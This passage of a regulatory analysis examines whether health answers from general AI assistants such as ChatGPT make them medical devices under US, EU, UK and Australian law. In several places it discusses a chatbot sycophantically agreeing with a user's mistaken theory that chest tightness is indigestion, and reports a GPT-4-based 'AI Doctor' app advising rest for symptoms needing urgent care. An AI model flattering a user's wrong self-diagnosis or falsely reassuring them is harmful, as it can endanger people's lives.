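The proactive updates may or may not qualify as a wellness feature. The FDA allows a wellness product to notify users that seeing a professional may be helpful, provided the notice names no disease, does not call the reading abnormal and contains no clinical threshold or treatment recommendation. The product also must not provide ongoing alerts to manage a disease. A message that someone's resting heart rate has been outside its usual range for two weeks, and that they might want to consult a doctor, would probably be allowed. It would not be allowed if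 it added that this can be a sign of an overactive thyroid. Because a language model writes each message anew, OpenAI would have to control the wording much more tightly than the maker of a watch with three fixed notices.

The meaning of "low risk" is also unclear for advice. Under the guidance, the test is whether a product pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that may endanger people without specific controls. All of the FDA's examples of products that are not low-risk involve physical hazards like burns, infection or electrical stimulation. In an example about an exercise tracker, the agency accepts that inaccuracy is a risk but considers it tolerable when the maker makes no claims about disease. A chatbot's danger lies almost entirely in being wrong about disease, which the low-risk test does not seem designed to measure.

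### Symptom checkers and enforcement discretion

The FDA drafted a single policy for all software in 1989 and withdrew it in 2005 because medical software had become too varied and complex, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). The agency now considers software function by function. It has published a list of functions that may meet the definition of a device but for which it does not intend to enforce the law "at this time".

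Two examples on the FDA's list describe symptom checkers. One uses "a checklist of common signs and symptoms" to give users a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional. The other gives users a questionnaire and recommends "the type of health care facility most appropriate to their needs". Together, they sound a lot like what an assistant does for the man with the tight chest when it works well. Several other examples resemble features of Health in ChatGPT.

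| Function the FDA leaves alone | Closest use of ChatGPT | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checklist that lists possible conditions | Suggesting causes of typed symptoms | Free text in; the answer may go on to recommend treatment |
| Questionnaire that recommends a type of facility | Advising a user to go to an emergency department | The model decides what to ask, if it asks anything |
| Trends and comparisons of vital signs | Charts of Apple Health data | ChatGPT also explains the trend |
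| Report on drug interactions, based on diagnosis and current medicines | Answers that draw on connected medication lists | The user can go on to ask which medicine to stop |
| No example | Explaining a laboratory result | |

OpenAI could make a decent case from this list. The FDA says the list is not exhaustive and that other innovative software may belong with it. Its policy also depends on what a function does rather than on the platform, so an answer typed into a chat window might deserve the same treatment as one from a form. If the agency tolerates a program that turns "chest tightness" and "arm pain" into a list of conditions, it would be strange to object to one that does the same in full sentences.

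The case against rests on the policy's rationale that these functions pose a lower risk to the public. A checklist of 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible sets of answers (2^20), and a computer can run every one before release. The maker can therefore confirm that no combination including chest tightness and arm pain leads to advice to rest at home. Nobody can test every possible free-text message, and a model may answer the same message differently tomorrow. The checklist also has no box for the user's own theory about indigestion, which rules out a sycophantic answer. The FDA added the newest dated example on its list in August 2016, well before ChatGPT existed, so the words "checklist" and "questionnaire" may only describe what symptom checkers looked like then.

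The discretion also has a limit. FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* describes it as covering software that helps people manage a disease "without providing specific treatment suggestions". If the assistant tells the man that his symptoms could be heartburn or a heart attack and that he should go to an emergency department now, its answer resembles the two symptom-checker examples. If it tells him that an antacid is fine, it has suggested a treatment. Legal status depends on the function the company intends, not on each reply, so one bad answer would not by itself make ChatGPT a regulated device. But a company that knows people ask questions like his about antacids would struggle to say that treatment suggestions are not part of what it offers.

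A company that relies on this enforcement discretion policy implicitly concedes that its product may well be a device. OpenAI has maintained that Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is the safer position if it holds. It could fall back on enforcement discretion, but the FDA could withdraw that policy by editing a web page.

Explaining laboratory results has the weakest protection of the features tested here, although OpenAI advertises it more than any other. No example on the list covers it. The closest one, on trends in vital signs, mentions temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, which people can measure at home and most people roughly understand.

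### Products with several functions

FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how the agency applies the rule that keeps a mixed product's non-device functions out of regulation. It defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so a program intended to store, transfer and analyse data has three functions. Because functions are separated by purpose rather than by code, one language model can have many functions even though a programmer could not find the boundaries between them in the code.

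The guidance is useful to OpenAI because the FDA does not intend to review a function under enforcement discretion "merely because it is part of a multiple function device product". If the agency decided that explaining laboratory results needed review, that decision would not lead it to review symptom checking too, assuming that the symptom-checker policy covers ChatGPT at all. Martin and Peile write that one function with a medical intended use may bring ChatGPT Health under the FDA's authority. That is true of the function itself, but much of the rest of the product would remain unregulated.

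This policy limits how far review spreads beyond a device function, but it can't keep the device function itself out of review. The limit may be weak in a chatbot. When the FDA assesses how other functions affect a device function, it considers, among other things, how well the maker has separated them in design. In January OpenAI had partly separated them. ChatGPT Health had its own memories, and health information never flowed back into other chats. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in a conversation about anything, and memories from health conversations can shape later ones on other subjects. OpenAI had a sensible reason for the change, since people don't keep their health apart from the rest of their lives. But a reviewer would have found it much easier to assess the health function alone in the January version.

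### The case for leaving assistants alone

OpenAI's main argument is about access. At the July briefing that Fierce Healthcare reported, Ashley Alexander, the company's vice president of health products, said that the average American doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that not everyone can get good care in time. People are left to make sense of scattered records alone. When a reporter asked about a lawsuit seeking to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators found it safe, Alexander replied that treating chatbots as the whole story behind people's medical decisions "really oversimplifies everything". The access argument holds only if people who consult an assistant end up better off than they would have been otherwise. That is plausible for someone who can't see a doctor for six weeks, but it is an empirical claim that long waits for doctors do not prove.

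The cost of premarket review strengthens the argument, because a company facing it might switch off health answers or offer them only in countries that require less. OpenAI already left whole regions out of its January launch. People who lost access would turn to search engines, or to freely downloadable models that nobody monitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), an October letter to the FDA, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, though it concedes that rules can be badly calibrated "in either direction". The Chamber represents the companies that would pay for compliance, including makers of foundation models.

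There is also a free speech argument against reviewing general assistants. Their answers are text, and in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech protected by the First Amendment. A publisher needs no licence to print a medical encyclopedia, even an inaccurate one. But software that reads a scan also produces information, and the FDA has reviewed such software for years. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer to a patient about his own blood test is more like the encyclopedia or the scan software.

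The comparison with web search is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because the public already accepts search engines. Alexander made it at the briefing, saying that hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online and that AI can make the answers clearer. Martin and Peile reply that a site like WebMD does not tailor its pages to a person's uploaded records, whereas a health chatbot does, and so presents its output as medical knowledge applied to that person. They are right about the difference, which brings both benefits and risks. An assistant that knows a man takes steroid tablets can give him a better answer than a general page on high blood sugar. It can also be wrong in a way that a general page can't, and he has less reason to keep looking. Search engines now also put AI-written summaries above their links, so they differ less from chatbots than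 they used to.

### Makary's remark and the FDA's record since

In March 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, endorsed the comparison with search. In an edited interview with Healthcare Brew, *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency*, he said that society had decided to accept the risk that a Google search or ChatGPT will sometimes give inaccurate medical information. He called it "a lion we can't outrun". He argued that the agency could not try to protect the public from every such answer if the technology was to develop.

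Makary was talking about which risks to tolerate. He did not say that ChatGPT falls outside the definition of a device. If it clearly did, the FDA would have no authority over it, and he would not have needed to discuss which of its risks to tolerate. His remark was also not a policy of enforcement discretion like the one on symptom checkers, which the FDA set out in guidance with examples that a company can compare with its own product. A commissioner's comment in an interview does not bind anyone, including the next commissioner. The comment is good evidence of why the FDA left general-purpose assistants alone in early 2026, but it is almost no evidence of what the statute means.

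His claim about society is also doubtful as a description of what happened. Congress has not voted on whether chatbots may give medical advice, and the FDA has not asked for comments on a rule that would allow it. Hundreds of millions of people began using the product, and the agency did not intervene. Nobody had to weigh the injuries against the benefits, though some people would still call this a decision by society, and it may even be a reasonable one.

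The FDA does not appear to have acted against a general-purpose assistant since then. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a warning letter to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google over health answers, or of any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a device. The agency does not publish all its correspondence, so it may have asked questions privately.

The FDA's main public step came on 18 August, when it issued a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices and asked for views on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that patients, care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for tools that fall outside the statutory definition.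 Because the discussion paper is about devices, OpenAI could accept every proposal in it and still maintain that Health in ChatGPT is not a device.

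## The European Union: general-purpose software and the strict rule for medical software

OpenAI left the European Economic Area out of its launch of ChatGPT Health, but Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same health questions. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, determines whether either product is a medical device there. European law relies more heavily than American law on what a company says about its product, and it is much stricter once the company claims a medical purpose.

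### Intended purpose is what the maker states

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (MDR, 2017) defines a medical device as an instrument, software or other article that its maker intends for one or more "specific medical purposes". For a chatbot, the relevant purposes are the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. An app that only forecasts someone's chance of developing diabetes would count as a device.

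The intended purpose is the use that the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials or statements" and in its clinical evaluation, which is the maker's assessment of the clinical data on the device. The definition does not include the product's design or the maker's knowledge of how people use it, though both can count as evidence of intent in the United States. In Europe, OpenAI's web page about its 700,000 physician-reviewed responses therefore matters more than the responses themselves.

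That page could matter a lot because "statements" is a broad word. A regulator could argue that OpenAI is describing a product for assessing urgency when it says it aims to better recognise when a person needs urgent care. OpenAI would presumably point to its disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, but the disclaimer doesn't mention monitoring or prediction. If the company brought Health to Europe with its alerts about new trends in Apple Health data, it would at least need to extend that disclaimer.

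The Regulation also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a business. Devices offered online to people in the Union must comply too, even if they run on American servers.

### Software for general purposes

A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties of its own. According to Recital 19 of the Regulation, software is a device when its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose, but "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting", is not, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. This distinction is the best argument OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have in Europe that their general-purpose assistants are not medical devices.

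The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar approach under the older device rules in Brain Products v BioSemi (2012). BioSemi sold a system that recorded the brain's electrical activity, and a competitor argued that the system needed certification as a medical device. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. It added that software doesn't become a device merely because people use it in a medical context.

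In Snitem (2017), the same court held that a program was a device because it checked a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it did not act on the body. A company therefore can't avoid the Regulation by arguing that a chatbot only produces text. Neither case involved a product that answers almost any question, so the court has not decided how far the general-purpose category extends.

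The most detailed official interpretation is MDCG 2019-11, non-binding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities chaired by the European Commission. The group revised it in June 2025, and its scope now explicitly includes AI. The consultancy Emergo by UL calls the changes small but meaningful, and advises makers to reassess how they classified their software, particularly if they put it in the lowest risk class.

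The original 2019 version of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* lists email, web messaging and word processing among its examples of tasks with no medical purpose of their own. An assistant is a poor match for these because it can write a diagnosis, whereas a hospital's email system carries one that a doctor has written. The legislators of 2017 can hardly have had such a product in mind, but nothing in the recital's wording excludes it.

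The guidance sets out a series of questions for deciding whether a program is a device. Suppose the man with the tight chest asks ChatGPT his question. ChatGPT is software, and it doesn't control another device. It does more than store, transmit or look up information, because it composes an answer. It also acts for the benefit of an individual, unlike a medical atlas. The only remaining question is whether OpenAI intends ChatGPT to have a medical purpose.

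"Simple search", such as looking up a library record, is not a device function. But a May 2025 draft revision of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) does not count natural-language searches that contribute to a medical purpose as simple search. Comparing an assistant to web search therefore doesn't avoid the question of whether it is a device.

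Both versions state that the risk of harm "is not a criterion" for deciding whether software is a device. If an assistant repeatedly told people having heart attacks to go to bed, that alone would not make it a device.

Europe also has no equivalent of the American exemption for professional decision support. Under the guidance, software is a device if it combines general medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, whether a doctor or a patient uses it.

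### Rule 11, step by step

The Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or in a higher class if those decisions could cause more serious harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

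| What a decision based on the software could cause | Class | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III | Notified body, and usually a clinical investigation |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb | Notified body |
| Less serious harm | IIa | Notified body, with less extensive review |
| Medical software outside the rule's other categories | I | The maker certifies the device itself |

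A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess devices. There were 51 for the MDR in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). A clinical investigation is a study of the device in people. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health software, explains that makers of class III devices generally need one but can sometimes avoid it, for instance by showing equivalence to an existing device.

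Clinical evaluation is a broader requirement that doesn't necessarily involve a new study. The maker must continuously collect and assess clinical data to verify that the device is safe and performs properly "when used as intended by the manufacturer". The maker of a symptom chatbot might try to satisfy this with neatly written cases. The definition does not specifically require cases in which the user suggests a wrong explanation, as the man did with indigestion. A careful notified body could ask for such cases, but it would have to think of the problem first.

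Suppose a company sells a chatbot that "assesses your symptoms and tells you how urgently you need care". If it wrongly reassures someone who is critically ill, that person could die, so on a literal reading of Rule 11 the chatbot belongs in class III. The guidance is less strict because it also bases the class on how much the software's information contributes to the decision. For a critical condition, software that diagnoses is in class III, software that drives the next step in care is in class IIb, and software that only informs is in class IIa. The international framework on which the guidance relies counts triage, which means sorting patients by urgency, as driving care, so this chatbot would be in class IIb.

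The company might reach class IIa by claiming only to inform users about possible causes. COCIR points out that a maker is free to define the intended purpose this way. The company could also exclude emergencies in its instructions, but a man who mistakes an emergency for indigestion wouldn't know the exclusion applied to him. Without such limits, a chatbot that accepts any symptom must be classified by the most dangerous use its maker intends, because the strictest applicable rule prevails.

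### The same model on both sides of the line

A company that offers a model as a general assistant and makes no medical claims has no duties under the MDR. If it offers the same model for assessing symptoms, it needs a notified body, a clinical evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, even though the model's answers could be identical. There is almost nothing between these two cases, because Rule 11 puts very little software in class I, the lowest risk class. One of the few examples of class I software in the guidance is an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive.

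Many companies have claimed a medical purpose without getting approval. In November 2024, Freyer and colleagues searched app stores and the web for health applications built on language models. They listed a selection of 16, 11 of them aimed at the public, and found that none had approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. The selection included a documentation tool and a World Health Organization information service, which may not have needed approval, but several others offered to assess symptoms or suggest diagnoses.

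The researchers looked most closely at Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a Hong Kong company with an estimated five million downloads. It had ranked among the 50 most popular free health apps in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. Its "AI Doctor" ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and introduced itself as a cardiologist, for example. When a tester described chest pain and nausea that got worse on the stairs, it mentioned a possible heart problem but recommended booking an appointment and resting. It suggested jet lag when told of chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight. Two physicians judged that both cases needed immediate medical attention, the second because it could have been a blood clot in the lungs.

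These were single test conversations, so they don't show how often the app made such mistakes or whether ChatGPT would have made them too. ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4 at the time, but the app was legally a device because its developer chose to call it a doctor. The app opened with a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice, but the developer contradicted this throughout the product.

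The line makes some sense, since people may well trust a "cardiologist" more than a general assistant. But it also rewards vagueness, because a company that specifies a medical use and tests its product for it takes on heavy duties that a competitor can avoid by claiming less.

### The argument for requiring approval

In *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (Nature Medicine, 2023), Gilbert, Harvey, Melvin and colleagues argue that chatbots giving medical advice should go through approval like other medical software. They say developers should define a chatbot's purpose and limits, restrict its output to that purpose, and validate it with suitable benchmarks and possibly clinical trials. They also say developers should not build health applications on models that were neither intended nor authorised for health care, and that a professional should make the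 final clinical decision.

The argument is appealing because it treats similar products alike. It is hard to explain to a patient why a questionnaire that suggests causes for chest pain needs a certificate but a more persuasive chatbot doesn't. Gilbert has a financial interest here, having held share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

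The argument is a strong reading of current law for products like Health Tracker and a weaker one for ChatGPT. Under Brain Products, the use of general software for medical questions does not replace the maker's stated purpose. A regulator pursuing OpenAI would therefore have to find a medical purpose in the company's own materials. Some of these could help support such a case, but a court could easily give more weight to the disclaimer and to recital 19.

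Another objection is that the MDR's methods would not work on a product with no fixed use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt explain in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) that makers must first define the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then estimate the risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. If the use is unclear, makers have no firm basis for the later steps.

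The paper's example is a language model that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. A doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess instead. The model may well answer, and the doctor is then using it for lung disease in general, a use its maker never evaluated. The doctor's suspicion can also influence the answer, much as the man's theory about indigestion might.

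Onitiu and colleagues are writing about models specialised for medicine, and the problem is presumably worse for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that makers work backwards from particular users, tasks and hazards to establish an intended use they can defend, and they do not conclude that such models should escape regulation. The maker of a general assistant might start with chest pain, medicines and laboratory results, and test each separately. These tests would never cover everything people ask, but they would go further than the current rules, which require nothing of ChatGPT.

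A company could also certify only part of its assistant. The guidance allows a medical module inside a larger non-medical program if the maker clearly marks the boundary and shows that the whole configuration is safe. This would suit the separate health space OpenAI launched in January much better than the version that replaced it in July.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 widens the difference between general-purpose and medical software. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. A symptom chatbot in class IIa or above must therefore meet a second set of requirements, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, but this too depends on the provider's stated purpose.

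The Act still affects general assistants, because it imposes separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer might examine health advice as one large-scale risk among several because of them, but they don't require it to show that its assistant responds safely to a man with chest pain.

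The high-risk duties for devices were originally due in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed exempting devices from most of these duties. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the exemption in their Omnibus deal of 7 May 2026. As a compromise, the Commission could limit the Act's application where device law already gives equivalent protection. The deal still needed formal adoption at that point.

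### The proposal to revise Rule 11

The Commission proposed the exemption on 16 December 2025 as part of a wider proposal to simplify the device rules. It estimates that the changes would save more than €3 billion a year. It argues that excessive requirements lead companies to withdraw devices or launch them late, which can also harm patients. Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal, and in April 2026 COCIR was still campaigning to change it.

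The new Rule 11 would make class I the default class for software. The main benefit of a lower class would be avoiding assessment by a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). But the draft puts software for a "non-serious situation" in class IIa, and software for serious or critical situations in class IIa or higher. Gleiss Lutz and COCIR both conclude that class I could remain almost empty. A chatbot that assesses chest pain would not benefit, since the draft keeps the distinction between informing and driving care and reserves class III for critical situations with a risk of death.

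COCIR proposes replacing that distinction with one based on professional oversight. A consumer chatbot for critical conditions would be in class III, while the same software would be in class IIa if a professional reviewed its output. For non-serious conditions, both would be in class I. Oversight is probably easier to verify than the difference between informing and driving, though a doctor who approves every answer without reading it provides little protection. The proposal would also suit COCIR's members, who sell largely to hospitals.

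The Commission's proposal would let a notified body and a manufacturer agree on a predetermined change control plan, similar to the American one, and this would help the maker of a frequently updated model. Neither version of Rule 11 would bring general assistants into device law, because the rule only classifies software that is already a device.

### Enforcement

No national authority appears to have taken action against ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini under device law. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but for privacy reasons. Freyer and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement even against the unapproved health applications, whose makers had often advertised a medical purpose. App stores could stop some of these products. Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* describes EU guidance from June 2025, which confirms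 that platforms have their own duties under device law.

The inaction may be partly due to the maker making the first assessment. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, tells software companies that they are responsible for determining whether their product is a medical device. If OpenAI concludes that ChatGPT is not one, it has no application to file, and an authority has to raise the question itself.

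Each member state can decide whether a product is a medical device, so ChatGPT could be regulated as a device in France but not in Germany. The Commission can prevent this by deciding for the whole Union, on its own initiative or at a member state's request, after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group. Its decision can cover a category of products, so it could settle the status of general-purpose assistants without waiting for a court case or a new law.

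## The United Kingdom and Australia: regulators on open-ended intended purpose

The UK left the EU before the MDR took effect, and device law in Great Britain still rests on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Australia regulates devices under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989. Under both laws, as under European law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, and both countries' regulators have recently considered how this applies to language models that will answer any question. The British regulator has collected outside opinions without changing its position on general assistants. The Australian regulator has published guidance that, taken literally, would require OpenAI either to stop ChatGPT from giving health advice or to withdraw it until it had approval.

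### The British position

In a March 2023 blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes "no claim that the software can be used for a medical purpose". A model is likely to be a device if it is "developed for, or adapted, modified or directed toward specifically medical purposes", or if its developer claims a medical use.

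The word "adapted" could apply to ChatGPT, since OpenAI has used physicians' reviews to change how its model answers health questions. But ChatGPT isn't directed toward "specifically" medical purposes, and the post doesn't say how much medical tuning would make a general model a medical one.

### The Airlock workshop

The MHRA runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies on how device rules apply to their AI products. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop for people from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups. It asked them how a maker can define and justify the intended purpose of a product that uses a language model, and how anyone could tell when the product had gone beyond that purpose. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports what they said and states that it is not MHRA policy.

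The participants discussed two real products, TORTUS and Nu. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes, and its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. The question was when note-taking becomes help with diagnosis. Nu is a health coach from the online provider Numan, which treats it as a wellness tool. Numan plans to have Nu explain users' own blood test results and wanted to know whether that would make it a medical device.

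ChatGPT raises the same question when the man with a fasting glucose of 140 asks what his result means. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary when it used a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or when Numan claimed that it did. They found the rules unclear on closely related statements, such as telling a user that her iron is low and telling her that she is anaemic. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

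Delegates agreed that a model's phrasing matters. They did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user. They thought a model was likely to be a medical device if it told users something new in definite terms, such as "You have this disease".

This test is a poor guide to danger. "It may just be indigestion" leaves the decision to the man with the tight chest, but he could die if he follows it. Read literally, the test even favours a sycophantic answer, because firmly agreeing with his theory tells him nothing new, unlike firmly saying he is having a heart attack. A developer could also train a model to say "may" every time without otherwise changing its advice. The workshop report itself notes that for products used by lay people, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as "direct diagnosis", a term that affects a device's risk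 class.

The delegates' view of disclaimers is more persuasive. They thought a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough when a model gives definite diagnoses, and that a product's function and risks should ultimately decide its status. This would be a real change, because the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material currently determine its intended purpose.

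The report mentions no votes and mostly presents the delegates as agreeing, but it does describe one conflict. If the maker of a regulated product restricts it to validated uses, people may lose interest and turn to a general-purpose model without such limits. Delegates therefore "strongly recommended" that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would also suit companies that sell regulated products, some of which attended.

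The MHRA would struggle to act on this recommendation because, if ChatGPT isn't a device, the agency has no power over its answers under device law. Compliance would also be hard to define. As one safeguard, delegates suggested that a model should send users to a professional when they type something high-risk. That would be the right response to the man with the tight chest, but the model would have to assess his symptoms to identify his message as high-risk.

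Delegates made several less drastic suggestions:

- The MHRA could set thresholds for "direct diagnosis" by a language model.
- It could create a light form of oversight for wellness products that affect health, without requiring a full quality system.
- People could have a way to report products that others use outside their intended purpose.
- Makers of products near the boundary could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a device and how they keep it from becoming one.
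- Makers could watch customer reviews for signs of unintended use, and avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools.

The MHRA would not enforce the Disqualification Statements, since they concern products outside its remit. The statements could also become outdated even if no one adds a feature to the product. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that the behaviour of products using language models can change significantly because of the model alone.

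Delegates pointed out that a low error rate before launch can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. If one in 10,000 of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week received dangerous advice, that would be 30,000 people a week. Yet a tester who ran 1,000 representative cases would have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.9999^1000).

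### The national commission

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to a call for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of those who responded, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. People who are content with the rules have less reason to respond, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

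The commission's recommendations, published on 10 September, include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The official announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), gives examples from within the health service, such as software that detects strokes. It is too late for a staged rollout of general assistants that people already use at home. Stronger powers wouldn't help with these assistants either, as long as the MHRA considers them unlikely to be devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) said a cross-government response would follow.

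### Australia's guidance for developers

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) starts from a similar test. It tells software makers that a product's status depends on "how they intend the device to be used – not all possible uses". It looks for the intended purpose in instructions, advertising, labels and technical documents.

Until recently, the TGA applied this test to language models much as the MHRA does. A 2024 version of the TGA's *Understanding regulation of software-based medical devices* (2022) mentioned ChatGPT and said that a product using a language model was unlikely to be a device if it had no medical purpose or claims.

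The agency's newer guidance on AI is much stricter. It dates from February 2026, according to Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026). TGA's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a developer who releases a language model to give consumers general information, then finds people using it for health advice, including diagnoses and treatment strategies. The developer must "implement controls to prevent the system from providing health advice", or stop supplying the product and seek approval for the new use.

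OpenAI fits this description closely, and it knows about the use because it publishes figures on how many people use ChatGPT this way. Running ChatGPT on American servers would not exempt it from the Australian rules, because the TGA treats software as supplied in Australia if people there can reach it through a website. If ChatGPT were a device, it would also need a sponsor, an Australian legal entity responsible for it.

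The TGA's example goes further than its test, which weakens its position. None of the documents the agency lists as evidence of intended purpose records what users do. The guidance calls the health advice "off-label use", although a general assistant has no authorised use to depart from. The TGA seems to assume that a company comes to intend a medical use if it knows about that use and keeps supplying the product. A court might accept this assumption, but the guidance gives no argument for it.

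*Same rules, smarter tools* (O'Sullivan, Li and Blendell, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Allens, reports that the approach has prompted debate, particularly among developers of general-purpose tools. The lawyers defend the approach by arguing that a company's responsibility for a device continues after launch. That is a good reason to make the maker of an approved device monitor its use, but it assumes that the product is a device. They also write that a developer "may be expected to" block the advice or seek approval, which is weaker than the TGA's "must".

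### From review to enforcement

The guidance followed a review of Australian law on medical software. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 14 findings after workshops with 305 participants and a public consultation that drew 53 responses. It concluded that the existing framework was largely appropriate and that Australia should not write special requirements for particular kinds of AI, such as language models.

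The review defined general-purpose AI as AI used for a broad range of tasks, "both intended and unintended by developers", and found that people often use AI products beyond their original scope, where nobody has validated their performance. It proposed no change to the definition of a device. It called for reconsidering the legal meaning of "supply", because the TGA may lack jurisdiction over products on overseas servers, and for urgently reviewing an exclusion for digital mental health tools. It also recommended that Australia respond to developments in comparable countries rather than move first. The example about language models seems inconsistent with that advice, because neither the FDA nor the MHRA has told developers anything similar.

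So far the TGA has focused on digital scribes, which do much the same job as TORTUS. It has been reviewing about 200 of them, according to The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*. A scribe counts as a device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment that nobody mentioned in the consultation. In August 2026, after 12 months of talks with suppliers, senior TGA official Tracey Duffy said the agency was moving to compliance action against companies whose scribes worked as unapproved devices. She expected some action within the next 12 months and ruled out new legislation, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

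The TGA plans to review health chatbots next, according to *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a July presentation by TGA official Gabrielle Harradine (2026). The slides describe health chatbots as having device functions that nobody has evaluated for safety or effectiveness, and they cite press coverage of ChatGPT Health failing to recognise emergencies. The TGA wants suppliers either to disable these functions or to include the product in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, the list of products that companies may legally supply.

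In July that review was still at the scoping stage. If it takes as long as the one on scribes, enforcement is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The TGA says it will begin with education and voluntary compliance, but its powers include injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. It sets priorities partly by how severe the harm is and how many consumers are affected, and general assistants would rank high at least on the number of consumers.

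A company that chose approval over blocking would have to supply clinical evidence. The TGA accepts synthetic data (data generated by an algorithm or simulation) as a supplement, but says it generally won't replace clinical data. A developer therefore probably couldn't rely solely on thousands of simulated patients with chest pain. The requirement would bring in evidence from real people, but neither the guidance nor the EU's rules specifically require cases in which the user suggests a wrong explanation.

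### Known use, disclaimers and borrowed models

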